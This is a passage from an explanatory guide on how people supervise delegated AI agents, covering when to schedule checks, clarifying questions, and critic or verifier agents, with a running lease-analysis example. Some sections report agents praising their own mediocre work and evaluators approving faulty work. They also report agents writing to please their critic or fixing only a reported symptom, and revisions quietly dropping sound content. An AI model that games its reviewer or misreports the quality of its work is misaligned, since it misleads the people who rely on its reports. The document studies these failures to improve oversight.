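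For the lease analysis, the message at the second pause could read:

> The figures for all nine stores are in the table below. I need your judgement on two points. Store B's costs include 60,000 pounds for a new roof, with nothing similar the year before. Should I count it as a normal yearly cost? At Store F, loyalty cards cover only a third of sales, so I plan to estimate customer moves using the distances between shops. If I hear nothing by noon, I will calculate Store B both ways and use distances for Store F.

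In the message, the agent asks about particular choices because "Are you happy with the data?" would invite a yes. Most participants in He and colleagues' planning experiment trusted flawed plans that looked well organised. Before a step that it can't undo, such as sending a letter, the agent should wait for an answer rather than rely on the noon deadline.

### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the number and position of checks as a scheduling problem. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said that anyone who had to check every step might as well do the job themselves.

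In most of the 40 trials, people followed the same four steps:

1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they had asked for.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went back to the start and inspected the steps in order until they found the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

The model finds the checks that minimise the total expected time for all this. Suppose a person has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is

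*T*[*i*, *j*] = *c* + *P* × *V*[*j*] + Σ *F*(*m*) × (*D*(*m*) + *f*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*[*m* − 1])

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *c* is the time to confirm the work at step *j*;
- *P* is the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right;
- *F*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one;
- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*;
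- *f*(*m*) is the time to explain the correction;
- *R*(*m*) is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*;
- *V*[*k*] is the lowest expected time from step *k* onwards, once a person has verified everything up to *k*.

The person spends effort on the check whether or not the work is right. If it is right, she continues from step *j*. If it is wrong, she has to find the first mistake, explain it and have the work redone, continuing from the last step known to be right. The redone steps can fail again. A program finds the best schedule of checks for the whole task by working backwards from the end and choosing the best next check from each step.

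Fewer checks make sense when steps are more reliable or each check takes longer, and more make sense when redoing work takes longer. Reliability can also vary from step to step. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a task more error-prone than the rest, and the best schedule had more of its checks there. In the lease analysis, the estimate of how many customers would move is probably the least reliable stage, so it is a good candidate for a check.

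### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Its errors were preset and modelled on mistakes real agents had made, so the agent always worked at the same speed and failed in the same way. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

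With intermediate checks, the average task took 228.86 seconds instead of 264.70, or 13.54% less. Times fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter, and they spent less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

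Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This fits the model, because when an error comes late, the earlier checks find nothing and there is little to redo.

The six trials compared for each participant all contained an error. A seventh, left out of the comparison, had none, so that people would not expect an error every time. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, such as 87.5% per step for an eight-step shopping task, about a third of runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. The 13.54% is therefore probably too high as an average for agents of that reliability, and more so for more reliable ones. The study also compared this schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people do better with it than with a simple rule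 such as checking halfway.

### A worked example with eight stages

A simpler version of the model shows the trade-off more clearly. Suppose the lease analysis has eight stages and each has a 90% chance of being right. A check takes 5 minutes. If it finds a problem, inspecting each stage takes 3 minutes and redoing each stage takes 10. For simplicity, assume that redone stages are always correct and that explaining a correction takes no time.

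With two checks, each covers four stages. There is a 10% chance that the first of these is wrong, in which case the manager inspects one stage and the agent redoes four, which takes 43 minutes. The chance that the second stage is the first wrong one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the repair then takes 36 minutes. The third and fourth stages add an 8.1% chance of 29 minutes and a 7.29% chance of 22. The expected repair time is

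0.1 × 43 + 0.09 × 36 + 0.081 × 29 + 0.0729 × 22 ≈ 11.5 minutes.

Adding 5 minutes for the check gives 16.5, and two such blocks take 33.0 minutes. The same method gives the other figures.

| Evenly spaced checks | Total minutes, 90% reliable | Total minutes, 98% reliable | Manager's own minutes, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 40.5 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Two | 33.0 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
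| Four | 35.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Eight | 50.4 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

At 90% reliability, two checks are best, but using four adds only two minutes, so the number only needs to be roughly right. Similarly, in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best policy that placed checks at random was only slightly slower than their schedule, with the same number of checks on average.

At 98% reliability, the second check takes more effort than it saves, and the two options break even at about 97%. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or less, and only at the end when it was 99%. More reliable agents need fewer checks, at least for catching errors of this kind.

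A single late check looks better than it is if we assume that redone stages are always right. In the full model, redone stages can fail again, and a schedule with one check at the end uses 59.0 minutes on average. The best schedule uses 40.4 minutes and, if nothing goes wrong, has checks after the third, sixth and eighth stages.

The last column of the table may matter most to a busy manager. The model counts a minute of waiting for the agent the same as a minute of her attention, and the agent's execution took 78% of the total time in the experiment. But a manager who has delegated the lease analysis can do other work while the agent redoes a stage. If only her own minutes count, a single check at the end takes the least time, even at 90% reliability. Intermediate checks are then worthwhile only if the agent's time is expensive, a deadline is near, or they improve the result in some way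 the model leaves out.

### Why analysis fits the model imperfectly

The model assumes that an output is either clearly right or clearly wrong. That assumption suits a task like filling a shopping cart, but it did not hold for some tasks even in the researchers' first study. One agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants could not say whether that was an error.

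Many choices in a lease analysis resemble the hotel example, such as whether to count the roof bill as a one-off or spread it over the length of the lease, and whether to renew a store that loses a little money but keeps a competitor out of the area. When the manager checks such a choice, they change the result by supplying a preference or a piece of knowledge, not by finding a mistake. The model doesn't include this benefit, so it may recommend too few checks. Nobody could express the "reliability" of such a stage as a percentage either.

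The model also assumes that people find every error they look for. In five of the 40 trials in the first study, participants missed an error. The formula overstates the value of checks that miss errors, and reviewers tend to pay less attention as the number of checks grows.

Finally, the model treats a stage as permanently correct once someone has approved it, but in an analysis, a later result often exposes an earlier mistake. The manager might approve the data table without noticing the roof bill, then see at the third pause that Store B's figures make no sense. She should feel free to reopen the table she approved.

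The model is still useful for deciding where a check would save the most rework, but it can't estimate how much a manager's judgement would improve the recommendation.

### Asking the user during research

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to that judgement by comparing research agents working alone with the same agents when they can ask the user questions as they work. The user answers questions but doesn't inspect the work, so the benchmark tests only part of what a checkpoint does.

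The 100 tasks come from an existing benchmark that pairs detailed research requests with finished reports, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model shortened each request by 10% to 90%, keeping its topic and main aim. The agent starts with this vaguer request, and the original report is the target. The agent can question the user, simulated by GPT-5.1, once while planning, up to three times while researching and once before writing, with one or two questions each time.

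The score averages five measures of how closely the agent's report matches the target report, including overall similarity in meaning and coverage of the points in the original request. It does not measure whether the report is true or well sourced.

| | Score alone | Score with questions | Gain | Tasks better / worse | Turns used (of 5) | Cost per report, alone → with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
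| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 | 63 / 24 | 1.3 | $0.47 → $0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 6.4 | 72 / 21 | 3.4 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 | 77 / 18 | 1.9 | $0.99 → $2.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 77 / 16 | 1.1 | $0.19 → $0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 93 / 6 | 4.6 | $0.02 → $0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 5.7 | 65 / 31 | 3.1 | $0.14 → $0.13 |
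| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 74 / 23 | 2.7 | $0.15 → $0.19 |

Every model improved, by 6.39 points on average (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). Scores were higher with questions in 74.4% of the 700 pairs of reports and lower in 19.9%. In the remaining 5.7%, the two scores differed by half a point or less.

Feng and colleagues take the 19.9% as evidence that being able to ask does not guarantee a better report. This is surely true, but the figure doesn't show how often questions did harm. An agent that researches the same topic twice will write two different reports even if nobody speaks to it, and the confidence interval does not cover that variation. Some reports would therefore have turned out better or worse without any questions.

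Asking more often did not reliably bring larger gains. Grok used about one turn per report and gained 8.0 points, while Qwen used three and gained 5.7. Weaker models tended to gain more, perhaps because they had more room to improve, so newer and stronger models might gain less. The extra cost was small except for Claude, whose cost per report more than doubled.

### Which questions helped most

Most models used nearly all of the one turn available for planning, averaging between 0.72 and 1.00. They differed far more during the research, where they used between 0.29 and 2.84 of three turns. Only Gemini and Llama often asked anything just before writing.

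On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues had two models ask at only one stage, to see which stage mattered most.

| Average score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning only | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research only | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing only | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Questions asked during planning helped both models most, even though the planning stage allowed one turn and the research stage allowed three. They produced about 90% of the gain from asking at all three stages for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so later questions were still worth asking with Gemini. The advantage of asking during planning fits some of Gulati and colleagues' experiments, in which information about the goal quickly lost value. With 30 tasks, the small differences between Gemini's stages could easily be due to chance.

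The scoring method seriously complicates all these results, because the simulated user answers questions by consulting the same target report that the agent's report is scored against. Any answer that reveals what the target covers will tend to raise the score. The researchers looked for copying and found little. They classed about 98% of the answers as statements of preference, and on a subset of tasks the scores were similar when the simulated user saw only a short summary of the target. But an accurate preference such as "I care most about costs in Asia" can steer an agent towards the target even if none of the target's text is copied.

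In a sense, a good delegator does that when she tells the agent what she needs, and the agent does better as a result. But real delegators often don't have a finished report in mind, so the gains are probably close to the most that such questioning can achieve.

A small test in which two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks gives some support to the benchmark. The average score was 71.25 with no questions, 76.76 with human answers and 78.42 with simulated answers. Human answers therefore produced about three quarters of the gain from simulated answers, though ten tasks are too few to be confident of that proportion.

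### Letting the agent decide when to pause

The manager doesn't have to fix every pause in advance. *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, ICML, 2026) presents SteER, a research system that decides when to pause as it works. It divides a question into branches, divides those again, and at each division weighs the expected benefit of asking the user against the burden of interrupting them.

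The cost of a pause is

cost = *C*₀ × (1 + pauses so far ÷ tolerance)

where *C*₀ is a setting between 0 and 1 for how much the user dislikes interruptions, and tolerance is roughly how many questions the user will put up with. SteER counts pauses and tolerance separately for each main branch of the research. With *C*₀ at 0.4 and a tolerance of one question for a branch, the first pause there costs 0.4 and the second costs 0.8.

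The benefit of a pause comes from the work it lets the agent skip. SteER gives each possible line of research a usefulness score and an estimated cost, both scaled to be comparable with the cost of a pause. It then predicts which lines the user would drop and adds up their costs minus their usefulness. Suppose the lease agent is considering a detailed study of refitting costs, with a cost of 0.6 and a usefulness of 0.1, and predicts that the manager would drop it. The benefit of asking is 0.5, so the agent should ask if a pause costs 0.4 but not if it costs 0.8.

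This is a sensible way to avoid wasted research, but the formula counts only the benefit of removing lines of research, although SteER's users can also propose new directions during a pause. It therefore omits the most valuable things the manager might say, such as that there is a new road past Store A or that head-office costs would continue. A fixed pause after the first results lets her raise such points even when the agent has no questions.

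Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions, each with an invented user and a checklist of what that user wanted covered. SteER covered the checklists best, scoring 85.7 out of 100. It beat the next best system, GPT-Researcher with a full description of the user, which scored 79.5, even though SteER started with only the first sentence of that description. With *C*₀ at 0.4 or more, SteER paused fewer than three times per report on average. A language model that decided for itself when to pause did so far more often.

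As in *IDRBench*, the simulated user had access to the scoring standard, here the checklist. SteER also differed from the other systems in how it explored and organised its research, so the pauses do not explain the whole difference. Better evidence that the pauses helped is that coverage generally fell as *C*₀ rose and pauses became rarer.

The researchers also asked 12 graduate students to compare finished reports, collecting 58 judgements on 20 questions. The students thought SteER's report fitted the described user better in 86% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the rival system. They read the reports on behalf of invented users and never experienced the pauses, so it is still unclear whether people would find the interruptions worthwhile.

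### Reviews in a long engineering task

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent system that builds engineering simulations, such as a model of how a bracket bends under load. As in the lease analysis, the work is long and each stage builds on the one before. The system drafts a specification and a plan for an engineer to approve, then builds the model step by step, testing each step before accepting it. While building, it consults the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision has large consequences, or when it has failed at a step a set number of times.

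The researchers ran six problems with published answers three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published value. The engineer reviewed the work 134 times, about seven times per run, approving it 107 times (79.9%) and asking for corrections the other 27. All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software.

The "engineer", however, was another AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did the work. It had no memory of earlier reviews and no access to the published answers. A second agent on the same model checked its decisions before passing them on. The researchers had a good reason to use an agent, since a person who remembered the first run could not review the second one independently. But the approval rate doesn't show how often a person would approve such work, or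 how long the reviews would take. Lei and colleagues say that practising engineers have yet to test the arrangement.

The finding about intent is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers set up the reviewer to reply with either an approval or a correction about intent, so it had little opportunity to correct the software. The number of corrections each problem needed is more informative. One problem needed none in any run and another needed three or four every time, so a delegator can't set a sensible number of pauses from the length of a task alone.

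The failures show that reviewing one step at a time can miss faults. Eight faults passed the tests for their own step and became part of the accepted model. In two of these cases, each step was sound by itself but conflicted with another. One such conflict, a mismatch of units, appeared only when the agent extracted the results. The attempted repair damaged the model, and the run ended with no answer. In the other failed run, the reviewer approved a stress that had the right size but the wrong sign.

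The lease analysis could go wrong in the same way. One table might give profit in pounds and another in thousands of pounds, with both correct on their own. The manager can catch this at a pause by tracing one store from the accounts to its recommendation, but not by approving each table separately. A wrong sign is just as dangerous, because it turns "closing loses 30,000" into "closing gains 30,000". At the last pause, the manager should ask what each number means for the chain and check that the recommendation agrees with it.

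### Redirecting work that is under way

People can also interrupt an agent without waiting for a planned pause. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents Deep Cognition, a research system that shows its working and lets users step in at any moment. Users rated it above the strongest competing system on six measures. The improvements were largest for detailed interaction (29.2%) and ease of collaboration (27.7%), and smallest for whether the results were worth the effort (8.8%), which is the measure closest to a delegator's interests. Ye and colleagues also report that Deep Cognition scored 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points higher than competing systems on difficult research problems.

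Users can steer a model gradually as it works. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tested a method that collects a user's preferences step by step while a model drafts the requirements for a software product. As the method collected more preferences, the drafts came closer to what the user wanted, with both simulated and human users.

An unplanned interruption depends on someone watching. Six of the eight people in the first study by Zhou and colleagues said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take over at any time. Being able to interrupt is useful when the manager learns something new, such as a landlord's offer, but it doesn't replace agreed pauses.

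After she redirects the agent, it may keep answering the old question. *SteerSearch* (2026) calls this answer-target anchoring and describes a training method to reduce it. During training, the user's goal changes at unpredictable points in a search. The model keeps the evidence it has gathered, but the researchers remove any answer it has already given so that the answer doesn't influence what follows. Many of the models Menon and colleagues tested had a similar problem when their goal changed partway through.

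Most delegators can't retrain a model, but they can borrow the idea when they write the new instruction. Suppose the committee decides halfway through that it will consider only three-year renewals. The manager could write:

> The question has changed. For each of the nine stores, should we renew for three years or let the lease lapse? Keep the accounts data and the estimates of customer moves. Discard your draft recommendations and work them out again from those figures. Then tell me which other parts of your work assumed ten years, and redo those too.

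Nobody appears to have tested this wording, but it gives the manager something to check. If the list of parts that assumed a ten-year lease leaves out the spreading of refitting costs, it is probably incomplete.

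## Checking the work with a second agent

Every checkpoint takes some of the manager's time, but a second agent can do part of the checking. It can read the whole lease report in minutes and compare it with the accounts line by line. How much this helps depends on what the manager gives it to check against.

### Four ways to arrange a check

| | Receives | Returns | Who acts on the result | When to stop |
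|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews itself | Its own report and working record | A revised report | The same agent | After one pass |
| A separate critic reads the report | The brief and the report | A list of objections | The agent, or the manager if the two agents disagree | When no serious objection remains, or after an agreed number of rounds |
| A verifier tests claims | Single claims, with the data, code or sources behind them | A pass or fail for each claim, with the evidence | The agent | When each claim has passed or the report marks it as unconfirmed |
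| A critic compares the report with the stated objective | The decision, the options, what would change the choice, and the report | Whether the committee could decide from the report, and what stands in the way | The manager for the measure and the options, the agent for the rest | When each recommendation follows from the rule in the brief, or only the manager can settle what is left |

The verifier has the narrowest job. For example, it would recompute Store A's contribution from the accounts and catch the swapped overheads. An ordinary program can check sums like these, but checking that a source supports a sentence usually takes a model. A report can still answer the wrong question even if every claim in it passes.

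### Why a critic needs the decision

Suppose the agent has returned the original ranking by reported profit, with Store A at the bottom. A critic receives the ranking, the accounts and the brief, which is only "rank the stores by profit". It confirms that every store appears, that the profits match the accounts and that the order is right, then approves the ranking. The ranking still points to closing the wrong store, but the manager probably trusts it more now that a second agent has approved it.

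A critic that also knows about the leases can reach a different verdict from the same files.

| | Critic with the brief alone | Critic with the lease decision |
|---|---|---|
| Are the figures right? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the measure right? | Yes, the brief asks for profit | No, closing Store A would not save its 200,000 of overhead |
| Is anything missing? | No, every store has a rank | Yes, the customers who would move to other shops, and an option for each lease |
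| Verdict | Approve | Redo the analysis using the change in the chain's profit |

These answers are invented, and a capable model might do better than the middle column. It may know that companies often rank stores to decide which to close, and warn about overhead unprompted. But it can't tell whether the warning matters. If the finance director wanted the ranking to check that the stores' accounts cover all head-office costs, reported profit would be the correct measure and the warning would be a distraction.

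No published experiment appears to have given a critic the same report with and without the decision it is meant to inform. A manager can run a rough version of this comparison by giving the report to two fresh sessions, telling only one of them the decision, and seeing which objects to the measure the report uses.

Her instructions to the critic could read:

> Attached are our decision, the agent's report and the accounts. First tell me which leases the committee would renew if it followed the report, and whether the report uses the right measure for that choice. Then list every problem that could change a recommendation. For each one, quote the passage, give your evidence and name the store. If you find none, say so. Finally, list any facts missing from these files that could change a recommendation. Do not rewrite anything.

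She should copy the decision from her own brief. If the working agent summarises it for the critic, the summary will carry over anything the agent misunderstood.

### Self-review against informed feedback

The easiest check is to ask the agent to review its own work. But early studies by Huang and colleagues (2023) and Tyen and colleagues (2024), as recounted in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), showed that language models often fail to recognise their own mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse when they try to correct them. The main difficulty was finding the mistake, since models could often fix one once somebody told them where it was.

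Sabharwal and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether this still holds for agents that search the web and write long reports. They took 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark that pairs research questions in ten fields with marking criteria written by experts, about 40 per task. Three models ran in the same open-source research system. After writing a first report, each model revised it under two conditions:

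- Self-reflection: the agent receives a fixed request to review and improve its report, which points to no particular fault.
- Process-level feedback: one model marks the report against the criteria. Another looks for patterns in what the report met and missed, infers what went wrong in the research, and writes advice on two or three themes, such as reading the primary legal texts. The researchers told it not to repeat the criteria, so the agent had to find the missing facts itself.

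Agents in the second condition then received new feedback and revised again. The score is the weighted percentage of criteria met.

| | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of feedback | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection barely changed scores overall, even though the agents ran more searches than they had for the first report. DeepSeek's revised reports met 199 criteria that the first ones had missed, but missed 198 that the first ones had met. One round of feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points. In both conditions, the agents lost 13% to 17% of the criteria they had already met, so the whole advantage of feedback came from knowing where the gaps were.

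This fits the argument that a critic is only as useful as the standard it checks against, but doesn't prove it. The model that wrote the feedback had seen the marking criteria, and the researchers scored the revised reports against those same criteria. The study didn't test a separate critic that saw only the question and the report, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from having a second reader and how much from that reader knowing what the report should contain. A manager's stated objective is also far less detailed than 40 expert criteria, so a critic given only the objective will probably bring a smaller gain.

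Feedback cannot help if the agent cannot find the information it needs. One task required quarterly cash figures for CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, and GPT-4.1 received feedback to use quarterly filings instead of annual totals. It recovered some of the figures but marked a crucial one as unavailable, and every calculation that depended on it failed. Its rewrite also replaced a correct net income with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from the list. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

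The second round of feedback was much less useful than the first. GPT-4.1's score fell 5 points because its new report failed 24% of the criteria it had previously met, while meeting 27% of the smaller number it had previously failed. The research system writes a new report each time, and GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations and hardly any of its wording. DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations and much more of its text, and failed only 9% of the criteria it had met. Keeping the text is the obvious explanation for the smaller loss, but three models are too few to establish this.

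For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved in the second round had averaged 44.7 beforehand, and those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Chance would produce some of this difference, since unusually low scores tend to be followed by higher ones. It still seems reasonable to ask for one revision by default, and for another only if the critic finds a serious problem.

### Revisions that remove sound work

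*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, ACL, 2026) examined these losses more closely. Its evaluation, MR DRE, tested five research agents on questions from three existing benchmarks. After the first report, the agent received one of three messages: a bare request to reflect and revise, a simulated user's request to fix one gap in the content, or a request to change the format. A model judged whether the agent had made the change and whether points from the first report were now weaker or missing.

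| | Made the requested content change | Earlier points weakened: self-reflection | Earlier points weakened: content request | Earlier points weakened: format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 94% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 93% | 21% | 34% | 28% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93% | 9% | 39% | 24% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90% | 10% | 32% | 23% |
| DR Tulu | 90% | 11% | 24% | 14% |

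The agents did what the user asked more than 90% of the time, but they also made much else in their reports worse. The 16–28% in the abstract matches each agent's average over the three kinds of message. After a format request, which should not affect content, coverage fell by 1 to 16 points for every agent on every benchmark. After a request to fill one gap in the content, coverage rose only for DR Tulu, and only on two of the three benchmarks. Some of the losses may come from inconsistent scoring of the same passage by the judge, but that is unlikely to explain losses of 30%.

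This is local optimisation. The agent satisfies the critic's comment but makes the report worse, and it can also undo earlier repairs. Sonar's second version satisfied 90% of all the requests it had received by then, but its fourth satisfied only 66%.

Sabharwal and colleagues' results look much better, even though one of their systems, LangChain's with GPT-4.1-mini, was almost the same as one of the five that Chen and colleagues tested. Feedback raised that system's score by 15 points in Sabharwal's study, while a single content request lowered its coverage by 5 to 12 points in Chen's. The questions and scoring differed, but the amount of feedback probably matters too. When Chen and colleagues pointed out several gaps in one message, all five agents covered more and weakened a smaller share of earlier points, so a critic should send all its objections together.

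The researchers tried two remedies on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step plan of edits before the agent saw it. In the other, a separate model with a search tool revised the report in the agent's place.

| After one content request | Points weakened | Change in coverage | Change in cited claims that their sources support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no remedy | 30% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
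| OpenAI: edit plan | 16% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI: separate reviser | 11% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu: no remedy | 26% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu: edit plan | 14% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu: separate reviser | 10% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The separate reviser protected the content best but did the most harm to the citations. A verifier's approval of the first draft therefore doesn't cover the second, so the verifier should run again after the last revision.

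When revising the lease report, the agent should change only the passages the critic objected to and keep a copy of the old version, so that the manager can compare the two sets of nine recommendations. If Store F has moved from "renew for ten years" to "let lapse" and no objection concerned Store F, the revision has probably introduced an error.

### Errors that two models share

A second agent adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this with 37 open models and nine sets of questions with known answers. One model answered each question and another judged the answer correct or incorrect. If the judgment was "incorrect", the first model tried again.

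Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the first model can keep trying until the verifier accepts something, the share of final answers that are right is

*a* × *t* ÷ (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The verifier's gain is this share minus *a*. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, 82% of final answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it makes many of the same errors as the first model and accepts 70% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 6 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate provides no gain, even if its verdicts are confident.

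Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from a different family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers. When one model checked another's answers, it accepted more wrong ones if the two models' solutions were more alike. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the newer families, already checked their work while answering in 96% and 73% of outputs, which may be why a further self-check added so little.

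Verifiers also brought larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Recomputing Store A's contribution is a mathematical task, but judging whether a supermarket's customers will drive four miles to the next branch is closer to factual recall, so a critic's approval of that estimate is weaker evidence that it is right.

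The questions were short and the models fairly small (up to 72 billion parameters), so the gains may not be the same size for long analyses. Choosing a critic from another developer is still an easy precaution.

Using a different model for the second agent does not protect against an error in what both agents read. Two agents from rival companies will both accept a profit ranking if all they have is the brief that asks for one. They may also both follow last year's memo on closing Store A if it is still in the folder.

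### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published an engineer's account of three agents that build software together. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program. An evaluator opens the program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and scores it on several criteria. If any score falls below a set minimum, the evaluator returns the work to the generator with detailed comments. In the first version, the generator and the evaluator also agreed before each stage on what the finished work should do, and for one stage they set 27 criteria.

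The engineer had found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. Using a separate evaluator did not remove the leniency, but it was much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Early evaluators found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer read their logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote the instructions. It took several rounds to get reasonable-seeming grades. Setting up a critic can therefore demand a good deal of a person's attention before it saves any.

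A single agent and the three agents received the same one-sentence request for a video-game maker. The game in the single agent's program did not respond to the controls, while the engineer could play the game in the three agents' program, which cost more than 20 times as much to produce. This is one comparison, and the system's designer judged the results. The extra money also paid for a larger program, not just for checking, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features.

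With a newer model, the engineer dropped the stages and moved the evaluation to the end. Building a music program took about four hours and $124, and the evaluator still found that several central features were displayed but didn't work. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth the expense only when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

For a delegated analysis, the weak point of this design is the planner, because it writes the specification from a single line and the evaluator then holds the work to that specification. If a planner turned "rank the stores by profit" into 16 detailed requirements, the evaluator would enforce all of them, even if a profit ranking didn't help the manager with her decision. She can prevent this by approving the specification as she would any plan, and by telling the evaluator what she originally needed to decide.

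The account also contains weak evidence that an agent can come to write for its critic. In an earlier experiment with web pages, both agents could read the grading criteria, and a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. The engineer also regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The evidence is weak because the criteria influenced even the first draft, before any feedback had arrived. Liu and colleagues' agents are a clearer example, because they fixed the symptom an owner had reported but left the underlying rule unmet. If every version is kept, the manager can return to an earlier one when she thinks the later changes only pleased the critic.

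### Critics that look for decisions worth reporting

A critic can also read the agent's working record and pick out the choices a delegator should know about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this ability, with 100 software cases in each of three parts:

- Unstated rules: the researchers delete several requirements from a project's documentation, and the critic must work out from the code which rules the documentation no longer mentions.
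- Changed behaviour: the researchers alter five documented behaviours in ways that the project's own tests don't detect, and the critic must find them.
- Real sessions: the critic reads the record of a real user's session with a coding agent, cut off just before the user objected to something. It must name the decision that needed the user's attention.

They also wrote a program that prepares the evidence. For a session record, it groups each request with the actions the agent took and what it reported, and keeps a link to the original text. Eight models took the test with the raw material and with the prepared evidence.

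All eight critic models were better at locating the altered code with prepared evidence than with raw material. On a scale of 0 to 1, their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 with raw material and from 0.41 to 0.71 with prepared evidence. On the real sessions, seven of the eight improved at naming the decision, but the best model reached only 0.52.

The critics' main difficulty was recognising what the user would care about, rather than hidden evidence. The researchers examined the failures of three models that had the prepared evidence, and in every failed real session that evidence included the relevant events. The scoring is strict, since a session may contain several questionable decisions and only the one the user later objected to counts. But anyone who delegates an analysis also needs the critic to pick out the decisions that matter to them. The record shows that the agent charged 200,000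 pounds of overhead to Store A, but a critic can tell that this line matters more than a hundred others only by considering the purpose of the analysis.

The unstated-rules part qualifies the argument that a critic given a poor brief must miss whatever the brief omits. These critics had incomplete documentation but still recovered some of the missing rules, because they had instructions to look for gaps. A manager who can't fully state her decision can ask the critic to list the choices the brief doesn't settle, which is more useful than asking whether the report satisfies the brief.

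Critics also raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not.

| | Flagged, decision present: raw | Flagged, decision present: prepared | False alarms: raw | False alarms: prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

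Luna caught nearly all of these decisions because it flagged nearly every session. Alerts would be less reliable in ordinary use than the table suggests, because far fewer than half of all sessions may contain such a decision. If 10 in 100 sessions do, GLM-5.3 with prepared evidence would raise about 20 alerts, five of them real. Luna would raise 85, nine of them real, and a manager would soon stop reading them.

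Telling the critic to be harsher is likely to add false alarms, as it did in Balani and Panda's experiment. It is safer to ask the critic to give evidence for every objection and name the recommendation it could change, as the sample instructions above do. The manager can then dismiss weak objections quickly.

### Reviews before execution and before reporting

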